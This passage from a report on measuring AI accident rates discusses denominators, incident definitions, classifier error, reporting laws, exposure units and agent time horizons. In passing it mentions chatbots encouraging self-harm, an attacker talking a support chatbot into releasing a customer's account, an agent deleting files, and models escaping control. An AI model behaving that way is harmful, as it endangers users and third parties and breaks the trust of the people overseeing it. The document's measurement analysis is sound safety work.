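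That is one injury a year for every 335 saws. At that rate, a saw in use for ten years has about a 3% chance of sending somebody to an emergency department.

The number of saws is itself an estimate, because owners don't register them. CPSC's *Table Saw Update 2019* (2019) describes a statistical model that starts with annual sales and removes saws as they wear out. It assumes an average life of 10 years for small bench saws, 17 for heavier contractor saws and 24 for cabinet saws, the heaviest type. The sales figures came from the manufacturers' trade association, the Power Tool Institute, and from a market research firm. Americans bought about 500,000 bench saws a year, so simply multiplying sales by lifespan would give about 5 million in use. The full model gives about 4 million.

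CPSC reports a range of 24.0 to 35.7 for the 2021 rate, calculated by dividing the lower and upper estimates of injuries by the same 10.039 million saws. The range does not account for error in the number of saws, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Buying more saws can lower the rate even if nobody is any safer using them, because a saw bought during the pandemic and used twice counts as much as one a cabinetmaker uses every day. The rate fell from 39.1 injuries per 10,000 saws in 2020 to 29.9 in 2021. A little under half of that fall came from an extra 1.2 million saws in the denominator, and the rest came from fewer injuries.

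A wrong denominator can greatly change an injury rate. National Consumers League's *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) reports an estimated 700,000 table saws in use in 2010, while CPSC's estimate for that year is 8.665 million. Dividing CPSC's injury count by the smaller number gives 430 injuries per 10,000 saws instead of 35. The 700,000 figure is close to the number of table saws sold in a year, so the campaign group may have confused annual sales with saws in use.

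One could also divide injuries by the number of users. Medical Xpress (2010) reports an average of 31,500 non-occupational table saw injuries a year from 1990 to 2007, and between 6 and 10 million people who owned and used the saws. That gives between 32 and 53 injuries per 10,000 users a year. Injuries rose by 27% over the period, but the rate per head of population didn't change.

CPSC's figures also allow separate rates for each type of saw. In 2017, investigators looked into individual injuries to find out which kind of saw had caused them. Combining their results with the 2019 estimates of saws in use gives these approximate rates:

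| Type of saw | Blade injuries, 2017 | Saws in use | Injuries per 10,000 saws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 16,100 | 4.0 million | 40 |
| Contractor | 7,000 | 1.4 million | 49 |
| Cabinet | 2,400 | 1.5 million | 16 |

Cabinet saws have the lowest rate. They may be safer to use, or their owners may be more experienced or use them less. CPSC can't separate these explanations because it doesn't know how many hours people use each type of saw.

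The same gap caused a serious problem when CPSC tried to find out whether a new blade guard worked. An industry standard has required the new guard since 2010. The 2017 investigation found 60.76 injuries per 10,000 saws with the old guard and 8.19 with the new one, a sevenfold difference. The type of guard was unknown in about a fifth of injuries. Even if all of those injuries involved saws with the new guard, the injury rate for saws with the old guard would still be nearly three times as high.

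But the overall injury rate had not fallen. By 2017, saws with the new guard made up 3.9 million of the estimated 6.9 million in use. If the sevenfold difference were real and nothing else had changed, the new guards should have roughly halved the overall rate. CPSC's later figures show 34.7 injuries per 10,000 saws in 2010 and 38.1 in 2017. In Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on staff report regarding table saw safety*, consumer groups said the sevenfold difference "defies common sense". The manufacturers argued the study underestimated the new guard's benefit.

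CPSC's staff said they couldn't explain the conflict. Old saws may last longer than the model assumes, in which case CPSC would have undercounted them and overestimated their injury rate. The staff recommended asking saw users about the saws they own and how they use them, alongside a new study of hospital cases.

Such a survey is hard to do well. Table saw owners are a small part of the population, so calling random phone numbers would find few of them, as CPSC's *Table Saw Survey Supporting Statement Part B* explains. CPSC's earlier *Table Saw Blade Guard Survey* covers 200 owners recruited through advertisements, and warns that its results don't apply to saw owners in general.

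Members of the public who commented on the 2017 investigation and a related proposed safety rule asked CPSC to calculate the risk per cut or per exposure to a saw. The agency replied in 2023 that it used the number of saws because it had that figure, and that the commenters had not supplied enough data for the alternatives. The dispute was part of a long effort to require saws that detect contact with skin and limit the injury. CPSC withdrew the proposed rule in September 2025 (CPSC, 2025).

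### One aircraft, several purposes

General aviation resembles general-purpose AI more closely than table saws do. It covers most civil flying outside airlines and charter companies, including private trips, flying lessons, crop spraying and business travel. The same small aircraft might carry a student on Tuesday and the owner's family on Saturday, and the pilot, the route and the pressure to complete the journey may all differ.

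In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and records the purpose of each flight. The Federal Aviation Administration surveys aircraft owners every year, asking how many hours they flew and for what purposes. Together, the two sources give an accident rate per 100,000 flight hours for each purpose. Personal flying has long had a much higher rate than corporate flying, in which professional crews usually fly well-equipped aircraft. The overall rate therefore depends partly on the share of hours flown for each purpose.

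The survey's breakdown of hours is a simple operational profile. An AI company could make a similar one by estimating what share of conversations concerns medicine, law or programming. It would then need to sort harms into the same categories, as the accident investigators do.

### What carries over to AI

Besides these narrower rates, governments publish totals of overall harm. CPSC's 2024 report estimates 59,900 deaths related to consumer products in 2023, or 17.6 per 100,000 people. BLS's *Fatal Work Injuries in Pennsylvania* gives a national total of 5,070 deaths at work in 2024. Governments can use such totals to see which problems are large or growing, but the totals are too broad to help someone choose a saw or a job. A national estimate of harm from AI could be useful in the same limited way.

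Data on exposure often come from a different source than data on harm. Hospitals record finger injuries but not the saws that never hurt anyone, so CPSC uses sales figures. The aviation agency runs a survey because accident investigators don't record uneventful flights. AI companies can log every request on their computers, so they are better placed to measure exposure than a saw maker, which doesn't know how many cuts its customers make.

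A table saw sold in 2015 is much the same as one sold in 2021, and a drug keeps the same chemical structure for as long as it is on the market, so researchers can combine several years of evidence about either. Five years of evidence about an AI assistant might describe several different models, which is one important reason the comparison fails.

The other difference is that injuries from saws are easy to see and trace. Somebody who loses a fingertip usually goes to hospital, where a nurse can record that a table saw caused the injury. Harm from medicines is harder to trace, since a headache may have nothing to do with the pill, but the doctor at least knows what the patient was taking. With AI, even a visible injury may not be traced to the assistant. If a parent gives a child too much paracetamol because of a chatbot's answer, the hospital will record a drug poisoning. It won't be counted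 as harm from the AI unless somebody asks where the parent got the dose.

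## Defining the event to be counted

A child's paracetamol poisoning recorded by a hospital is the last event in a chain. If an AI assistant was involved, the assistant gave a wrong dose, a parent believed it, and nobody noticed in time. Anyone calculating an accident rate has to decide which event in the chain to count, and the choice can change the total several hundredfold.

An error is an output that is wrong by some stated standard, whether or not it hurts anyone. An incident is an event that caused harm or nearly did, and an accident is an incident in which the harm occurred. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* illustrates the difference with a small fire in a cockpit. In aviation, the fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them while they put it out.

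### Two definitions of an AI incident

The vocabulary for AI is less settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus on what an AI incident is. Two organisations that collect incidents use different definitions.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard".

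The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, puts harm and near harm together. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, require an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. The two definitions would sort the same events like this:

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose from an assistant harms a child | Incident | Incident |
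| A pharmacist stops the parent just before a dangerous dose | Hazard | Incident |
| An assistant gives a dangerous dose that nobody uses | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not an incident |

The database counts a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked.

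Both collections group news reports about the same event, so one record can stand for one victim or for thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching records for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms. In transport, IATA counts accidents, however many people die in each, while NHTSA counts deaths. Anyone publishing an AI accident rate needs to state whether it counts events or individual harms.

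### From an error to harm

The chance that one use of an AI system ends in harm through an error is a product of four chances:

*P*(harm) = *P*(error) × *P*(someone relies on it) × *P*(no check catches it) × *P*(it does damage)

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The following example uses invented numbers for an assistant that answers 10 million questions a year about children's doses:

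| Step | Chance (invented) | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | – | 10,000,000 |
| The answer is wrong | 1 in 500 | 20,000 |
| The parent relies on it | 30% | 6,000 |
| Nobody catches the mistake | 10% | 600 |
| The dose harms the child | 5% | 30 |

The error rate is 2,000 per million questions and the accident rate is 3 per million. Halving any one of the four chances halves the accident rate, so a company could make the service safer without changing the model, perhaps by telling parents to check the packet. But if a new model makes half as many errors and parents become twice as likely to rely on its answers, just as many children come to harm.

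The four chances have to describe the same errors. A pharmacist is more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a slight one. If checks catch 90% of all wrong doses but 99% of the dangerous ones, about 3 children are harmed instead of 30. An analyst who measured each step separately and multiplied the averages would overestimate the harm tenfold. The analyst could also underestimate it, for instance if the check is a second copy of the same model and tends to miss the mistakes the first copy makes.

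Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations with American users about suicide or self-harm in 2025. In the OECD's collection of news events, they found three individual cases of physical harm that year, involving four people. They based the first figure on the assumption that data from OpenAI also hold for other companies' chatbots, and the second leaves out every case that never reached the news. Even with perfect data, the two figures would differ because one counts bad responses and the other counts people who were hurt.

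### What counts as an error

A general-purpose assistant has no overall specification, but some of its tasks have a clear standard for a correct answer. When a user asks how much medicine to give a child, an analyst could count any answer above the packet's maximum dose for the child's weight. Errors in a contract summary are harder to count, since two solicitors may disagree about whether it was wrong to leave out a clause. There may be no useful standard for a fantasy novel.

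Atherton and McGregor describe a failure as something harmful that goes against the intended task or "reasonable expectations", so somebody must still decide what was reasonable. The practical answer is to write a standard for each task before looking at any outputs, then have two people judge the same sample and publish how often they disagree.

Counting harms instead avoids part of this difficulty. The OECD's definition allows this because it covers harm from using an AI system as well as harm from a malfunction.

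### Grading severity

Without severity grades, a death and a wrongly suspended account each add one to the total. Atherton and McGregor say that either kind of event can qualify as an incident, though a user's annoyance or a routine outage can't. Minor events are usually far more common than serious ones, so a rate that ignores severity can fall while deaths rise.

The OECD grades actual harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health, or comparable damage to infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. Each grade could have its own rate, like the ones Waymo reports for serious injuries, all injuries and airbag deployments. The more serious grades would have few events, but people are less likely to overlook a death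 than a minor loss.

The boundaries between grades are still vague. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious, and note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. A rule such as "the patient spent a night in hospital" would be cruder than "serious harm to health", but two people applying it would be more likely to get the same count.

### When misuse is an accident

Some harms occur without any error by the AI. If a criminal asks a system to copy somebody's voice and uses the copy to steal from that person's parents, the system may have done exactly what he asked. Both the OECD and the AI Incident Database count deliberate misuse, so their totals include many events that few people would call accidents.

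It makes sense to consider the user's intent when deciding what to count as an accident. A parent who enters a child's weight in pounds instead of kilograms has misused the assistant by mistake. Designers should expect such mistakes, so a resulting overdose belongs in the count.

The voice scam belongs in a separate count, partly because it has no good exposure figure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't declare themselves and that failed attacks go unreported. Some cases fall between the two counts, such as when an attacker talks a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account. The customer did nothing wrong, but the number of such events depends on how hard attackers try as well as on how often people use the chatbot. Whoever publishes the rate should say which count includes these cases.

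### Whether the AI caused the harm

Harm that follows the use of an AI may be unrelated to that use. Suppose 100 million adults use an assistant in one week, and people like them die at a rate of 5 per 1,000 a year. About 9,600 of them would die in the following week even if the assistant had no effect on them. Some would have asked it about their symptoms, because people who feel ill often do.

Atherton and McGregor use a "but-for" test, which an event fails if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause. If a parent gives a child a wrong dose suggested by an AI, the poisoning can pass the test even if a pharmacist also made a mistake, but it fails if the parent would otherwise have copied the same dose from a website. The editor has to guess what the parent would have done, usually from news reports. The database records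 allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

European law requires less evidence of causation for some reports. Under *Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, a company must report a serious incident once it establishes a "reasonable likelihood" that its system caused the incident. If somebody has died, suspicion is enough. This suits a regulator that wants early warnings, but a rate based on these reports would include some deaths that the AI didn't cause.

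With enough cases, researchers can estimate the harm without determining what caused each one. Suppose 12 in 100,000 children are poisoned in families that ask an assistant about doses, and 10 in 100,000 in similar families that don't. The assistant would account for about 2 extra poisonings per 100,000 children, though researchers couldn't identify which ones. The comparison works only if the families really are similar, a difficulty that also affects studies of off-label prescribing. It also subtracts any poisonings the assistant prevented, which Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis has to do.

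### Finding rare events with an imperfect judge

A company can't have people read 10 million conversations, so it would probably use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is really harmful, which makes 100 in all. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest:

- Harmful conversations flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
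- Harmless conversations flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

The classifier flags about 10,090 conversations, and fewer than one in 100 of them is harmful. A company that counted every flag as a harm would report a rate about 100 times too high.

In principle, an analyst can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, the formula correctly gives 100 harmful conversations. But if the analyst assumes a false-flag rate of 1 per 1,000 and the real rate is 1.01 per 1,000, the formula gives 211. If the real rate is 0.99, it gives −11, which is impossible. To know the rate to within about 1%, the company would need to see around 10,000 false flags, which means testing the classifier on about 10 million conversations already known to be harmless.

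Having people read the 10,090 flagged conversations is more practical. If they judge accurately, they will find the 90 harmful ones. The 10 that the classifier missed are scattered among nearly 10 million others, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one. The company would have to estimate the catch rate another way, perhaps by planting examples it knows to be harmful, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

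A second classifier can replace some of the reading. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, it will keep 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and only about 10 of the 10,000 false flags. Far more false flags would remain if the two classifiers tended to make the same mistakes.

False positives are a smaller problem when the events are less rare. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep roughly 10 to 30 as incidents or hazards. If the models wrongly kept one in 1,000 of the rest, they would add only about one false event a day.

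### What the law makes companies report

Companies could report some of the missing events, and a few laws now require them to. Mengesha and colleagues summarise two such rules in the EU's AI Act. Article 55 applies to companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety parts of certain products. Both cover "serious incidents", a category close to the OECD's.

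California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models (general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report "critical safety incidents".

| Law | Time limit for a report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In force since August 2026, but with little to apply to yet |
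| California SB 53 | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 applies to few systems so far because the EU delayed the rules on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It didn't postpone Article 73 itself, but hardly any system will legally count as high-risk until those dates. Systems already on the market by then will mostly stay exempt unless their design changes significantly.

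The American laws leave out most of what an accident rate would count. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the events that qualify in New York, and California's definition is much the same. Qualifying events include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, committed an act such as a cyberattack or assault without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Wrong answers about children's doses would probably never qualify, even if they harmed many children.

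Even dramatic events can fall outside the definition. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law that also includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

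None of these laws requires companies to report how much people used the system, so the reports provide a count of incidents but not the usage figures needed to calculate a rate. IRMI, which publishes guidance for insurers, lists four items a New York report must contain: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. From 2028 the state will publish anonymised totals, which won't show whether a rise came from more dangerous models or from more use.

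## Choosing the unit of exposure

After counting the harms, an analyst has to choose a unit of exposure. Each additional unit should add roughly the same opportunity for harm, as each take-off does for runway accidents. There are at least seven candidate units for AI systems, and none meets that condition for every kind of harm.

| Unit | What it suits | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Errors that are visible in a single answer, such as a wrong dose | The company running the model |
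| Conversation | Harm that develops over many messages | The company running the assistant |
| Task | Work with a clear end, such as a refund | The business that set the task |
| User-week (one person using a service in one week) | Harm from repeated use | The company running the service |
| Agent-hour | Long jobs that nobody supervises | The company running the agent |
| Decision influenced | Hiring, lending and medicine | The employer, bank or hospital, if it keeps records |
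| Person affected | Harm to people who may never use the AI themselves | Often nobody, so analysts rely on surveys and censuses |

A system's operator usually has the best exposure data, but also an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't think this interest invalidates the evidence. They want operators to be open about their definitions and methods, and outsiders to replicate the results where they can.

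### Outputs, conversations and tasks

Outputs are the easiest unit to count, but their number depends on how the product works. Suppose an assistant starts asking for a child's weight before it suggests a dose. Each request now takes two outputs instead of one, so if the same number of children are harmed, the rate of harm per output halves. The problem is worse with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, because one job can involve hundreds of outputs.

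A conversation is a better unit when no single reply looks dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues mention news stories about people who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. They also note that some models respond worse as a conversation gets longer. One long conversation may therefore carry more risk than ten short ones with the same total number of messages. A company could lower its rate per conversation by making the assistant start a new one each day.

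When exposure is measured in tasks, it should count attempts rather than completions. If an agent deletes a customer's files halfway through a job and then stops, the harm goes into the numerator, but the job never enters a count of completed tasks. With 1,000 attempts, 800 completions and 4 harms, the rate is 4 per 1,000 attempts or 5 per 1,000 completions. If the agent became more cautious and abandoned another 100 jobs but still caused 4 harms, its rate per completion would rise while its rate per attempt stayed the same.

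### Users, decisions and people

OpenAI reports that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, a figure Mengesha and colleagues use in their own estimates. This rate per user-week describes how many users may be at risk, not how many the chatbot harmed. Converting it to a yearly figure requires knowing whether the same people appear each week. If the service keeps the same users all year, the yearly share could range from 0.15%, if the same people appear every week, to 7.8%, if different people do.

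A user-week also gives the same weight to someone who asks one question and someone who talks to the assistant all day, so heavier use alone can raise harm per user-week.

Decisions are a natural unit for hiring, but *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why nobody can count them. By one estimate, 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. But employers don't have to disclose when AI helps screen candidates, and vendors don't report how many decisions their products handle. Even better records wouldn't settle what counts as influence. If a program ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications, the program has arguably influenced 500 decisions, but the recruiter may remember making only 20.

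Counting people affected includes people who never used the AI, such as the job applicants. It works badly for deliberate attacks such as voice scams, because nobody knows how many people the criminals targeted. Suppose that in a population of 100 million, criminals call 200,000 people in a year and 1,000 of them lose money. The rate is 10 per million inhabitants, or 5,000 per million people called. If criminals call twice as many people the next year and each call is half as likely to succeed, the rate per inhabitant stays the same while the rate per person called halves.

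### Three rates for one hospital

Santoro considers medicine the hardest case and describes three possible denominators. The most detailed is the model inference, which is any output of an AI system, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The broadest is the patient encounter, which counts if any AI system was active during it.

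Suppose a hospital records 12 harms in a year:

| Unit | Amount in the year | Harms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Model inference | 1,000,000 | 12 |
| AI-assisted decision | 40,000 | 300 |
| Patient encounter | 5,000 | 2,400 |

The vendor could advertise a rate of 12 per million and a patients' group could complain about 2,400, and both figures would be correct. The rate per inference can also be lowered easily without making anybody safer. If the hospital installs a program that recalculates risk scores in the background and adds a million inferences a year, the rate falls to 6 per million.

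Inferences, encounters and decisions are all difficult to use in practice. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of inferences, and Santoro says current health IT systems can't trace which of them contributed to a harm. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives an AI with a trivial role the same weight as one that drove the main clinical judgement. Decisions are probably the best choice for a hospital reviewing its system, because a recommendation can change a patient's care only if somebody acts on it. Most electronic health records don't flag these decisions, although Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. The hospital would need a separate count for any AI that acts without a clinician, for instance by reordering a waiting list.

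Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care. Suppose 6 of the hospital's 12 harms occurred in 500 encounters with uninsured patients. Their rate would be 12,000 per million encounters, compared with about 1,300 for everyone else.

### Writing the question down

Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard form, called SORT, for questions about AI harm: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity that exposes the subject to harm, R is the risk event, and T is the timeframe. The subject can be a person, a conversation or a whole deployment, so there can be several valid questions about the same harm.

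A pharmacy with a chat assistant could ask:

*Among conversations with our assistant in which a user asks how much paracetamol to give a child, how many contain a dose above the packet's maximum per month?*

In the question "Of the conversations in which someone asks how much medicine to give a child, how many contain an excessive dose?", the words before "how many" define the exposure. If there are 20,000 such conversations in a month and 40 contain an excessive dose, the error rate is 2 per 1,000 conversations. The accident rate can be calculated with the same exposure by changing the risk event from an excessive dose to a poisoned child.

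A bad question can have the same form:

*Among people who use AI, how many are harmed per year?*

For general-purpose AI, "use" covers both asking about a medication dose and writing a fantasy novel, and "harm" could mean a death or a wasted afternoon. Two competent analysts could therefore calculate accident rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Questions can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of counting teenage suicides that involved a language model. Few recorded incidents would match fully, but many would match in part, because the person was an adult or survived. They treat a high share of partial matches as a sign that the question may need revising.

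Even a well-written question may have no reliable answer. Mengesha and colleagues prefer a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, they combine partial sources, and if that isn't possible, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

### A denominator that changes the ranking

Some denominators depend on how well the system itself performs. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can decline to answer. The company's "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by all the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

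hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

This helps to show whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. But people who ask a question can't tell beforehand whether the model will fail on it. They would want to know the number of wrong answers per question asked, which can put models in the opposite order. Here are two invented models, each given 100 questions:

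| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 18% |
| Model B | 40 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 30% |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but its users get more wrong answers. Learning can even raise the hallucination rate. If Model B learned the answers to 10 of the questions it used to decline, its rate would rise from 50% to 60%, though it would give no more wrong answers.

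The same reversal may have happened with real models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% but answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. In October, it had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. If Astra fails on fewer than about 85 questions for every 100 that Opus fails on, it gives fewer wrong answers overall. To give fewer than Carbon, it would have to fail on fewer than 19 for every 100 that Carbon fails on, which is much less likely. Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Carbon was the least likely to hallucinate. Compared with Astra, that is probably true whether wrong answers are counted per failed question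 or per question asked.

### Hours of an agent's work

Harms per hour, the kind of rate engineers calculate for a pump, is a poor measure for an AI agent, even one that works alone for hours. If a new version of the agent works twice as fast and is just as risky on each task, its harms per hour double. The research organisation METR instead measures a task by how long it would take a human expert, as in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time.

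Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model based on METR's data. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the same length as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 89% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of steps, and failing at any step ruins the whole task.

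If the model were right, agents would fail at a steady rate per hour of human work, much as cars crash at a steady rate per mile. Human time would then be an excellent unit of exposure for failures, and an analyst could add ten-minute and four-hour tasks together. Ord presented the constant rate as only roughly true and didn't know whether it would hold for tasks outside METR's collection.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had let the failure rate change with the length of the task, by raising *t*/*h* to a power *k*. A value of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower value means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. For a 50% time horizon of one hour, those values give these chances of success:

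| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The statistical models' predictions differ most at very high reliability, which is what matters for dangerous work. With a constant rate, this agent would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds, but with *k* = 0.6, the tasks would have to be about 3 seconds long. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with *k*, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Even the 50% horizons depend on the method. Fixing one modelling mistake shortened those of recent AI models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

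The fall in the failure rate may also be an illusion, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that curves of this kind can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in every hour, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. The agent will succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk stays constant within each task, but the second hour looks much safer than the first because easy tasks make up most of the successes at two hours.

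Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. On chains of arithmetic, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on its first 48 steps when the task had 96. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Results from two open models doing artificial sums are limited evidence about agents at work, but they give reason to doubt that an hour within a long job carries the same risk as a job that lasts an hour.

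Zhao compared repeated attempts at the same METR tasks and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For some of the strongest models, the rates seemed to rise. That conclusion depends on the start of a long task being as easy as a short task, an assumption that failed in the arithmetic experiments.

Equal amounts of human time can also carry very different risks of failure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Ten 3-minute tasks take a person as long as one 30-minute task, but they give an agent ten chances to fail, each nearly as likely as failure on the longer task. The failure rate per human hour would be roughly ten times as high for the short tasks.

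The kind of work matters as well as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's own research that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Results on test tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

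All these figures measure failed tasks rather than harms. To calculate an accident rate, a company that runs agents would do better to measure exposure in attempted tasks, sorted by kind and length, than in hours.

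## Describing how the system is used

A company that counts attempted tasks by kind has started to build an operational profile. Software engineers use these profiles to estimate how often a program will fail. A program doesn't wear out, and it fails only when particular inputs trigger its faults, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it receives.

Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treat users' inputs as random. Nobody knows exactly what users will enter next, but some inputs are more common than others, and the operational profile records how common each one is.

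For a program with many tasks, the calculation is a sum:

failure probability = sum over all tasks of (share of use × failure probability on that task)

This is the weighted average that combines separate accident rates into an overall one, applied here to failures instead of harms.

Testers can also estimate the total directly by drawing test cases at random in the profile's proportions. In an example from Musa and Ackerman, testers saw 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time and corrected the faults behind them. Failures became rarer as testing continued. The estimated current rate, from a statistical model, was about 0.85 failures per hour, with 95% confidence that it was no more than 1.5. This was still above the target of 0.05.

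### Faults that surface once in 5,000 years

The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, which Xingyu Zhao (2026) recounts in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Customers can still discover such a fault within a few years if thousands of them run the same program.

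Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years would prevent ten times as many. A programmer who wants to reduce the failure rate therefore needs to know which faults users run into, because fixing a long list of bugs may make almost no difference to users.

Zhao applies the same reasoning to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A driving instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, while an examiner tries to judge how the learner will drive on ordinary roads. Many benchmarks are like the instructor's lesson, because their designers choose hard questions to expose weaknesses. The share of wrong answers on such a benchmark may differ greatly from the failure rate a particular user experiences.

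Testers can correct for this if they know the profile. If hard questions make up half of a test but 2% of actual use, the failure rate on hard questions should get a weight of 2% in the overall rate. But weighting can't correct for tasks that the test left out.

### From a coin toss to a language model

Zhao argues that reliability means the same thing for a language model as for any other software, but is much harder to model. The paper compares five problems on ten dimensions. Three of the five are below; the others are image classifiers and self-driving cars.

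| What the analyst must settle | Coin toss | Safety software in a plant | Language model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Chance of heads | Chance of a dangerous failure on demand | Chance of failure per task, or average severity |
| The unit | One toss | One demand | One task, perhaps over several messages |
| What counts as failure | Tails | The specified function is not performed | Anything from an unresolved request to a privacy leak |
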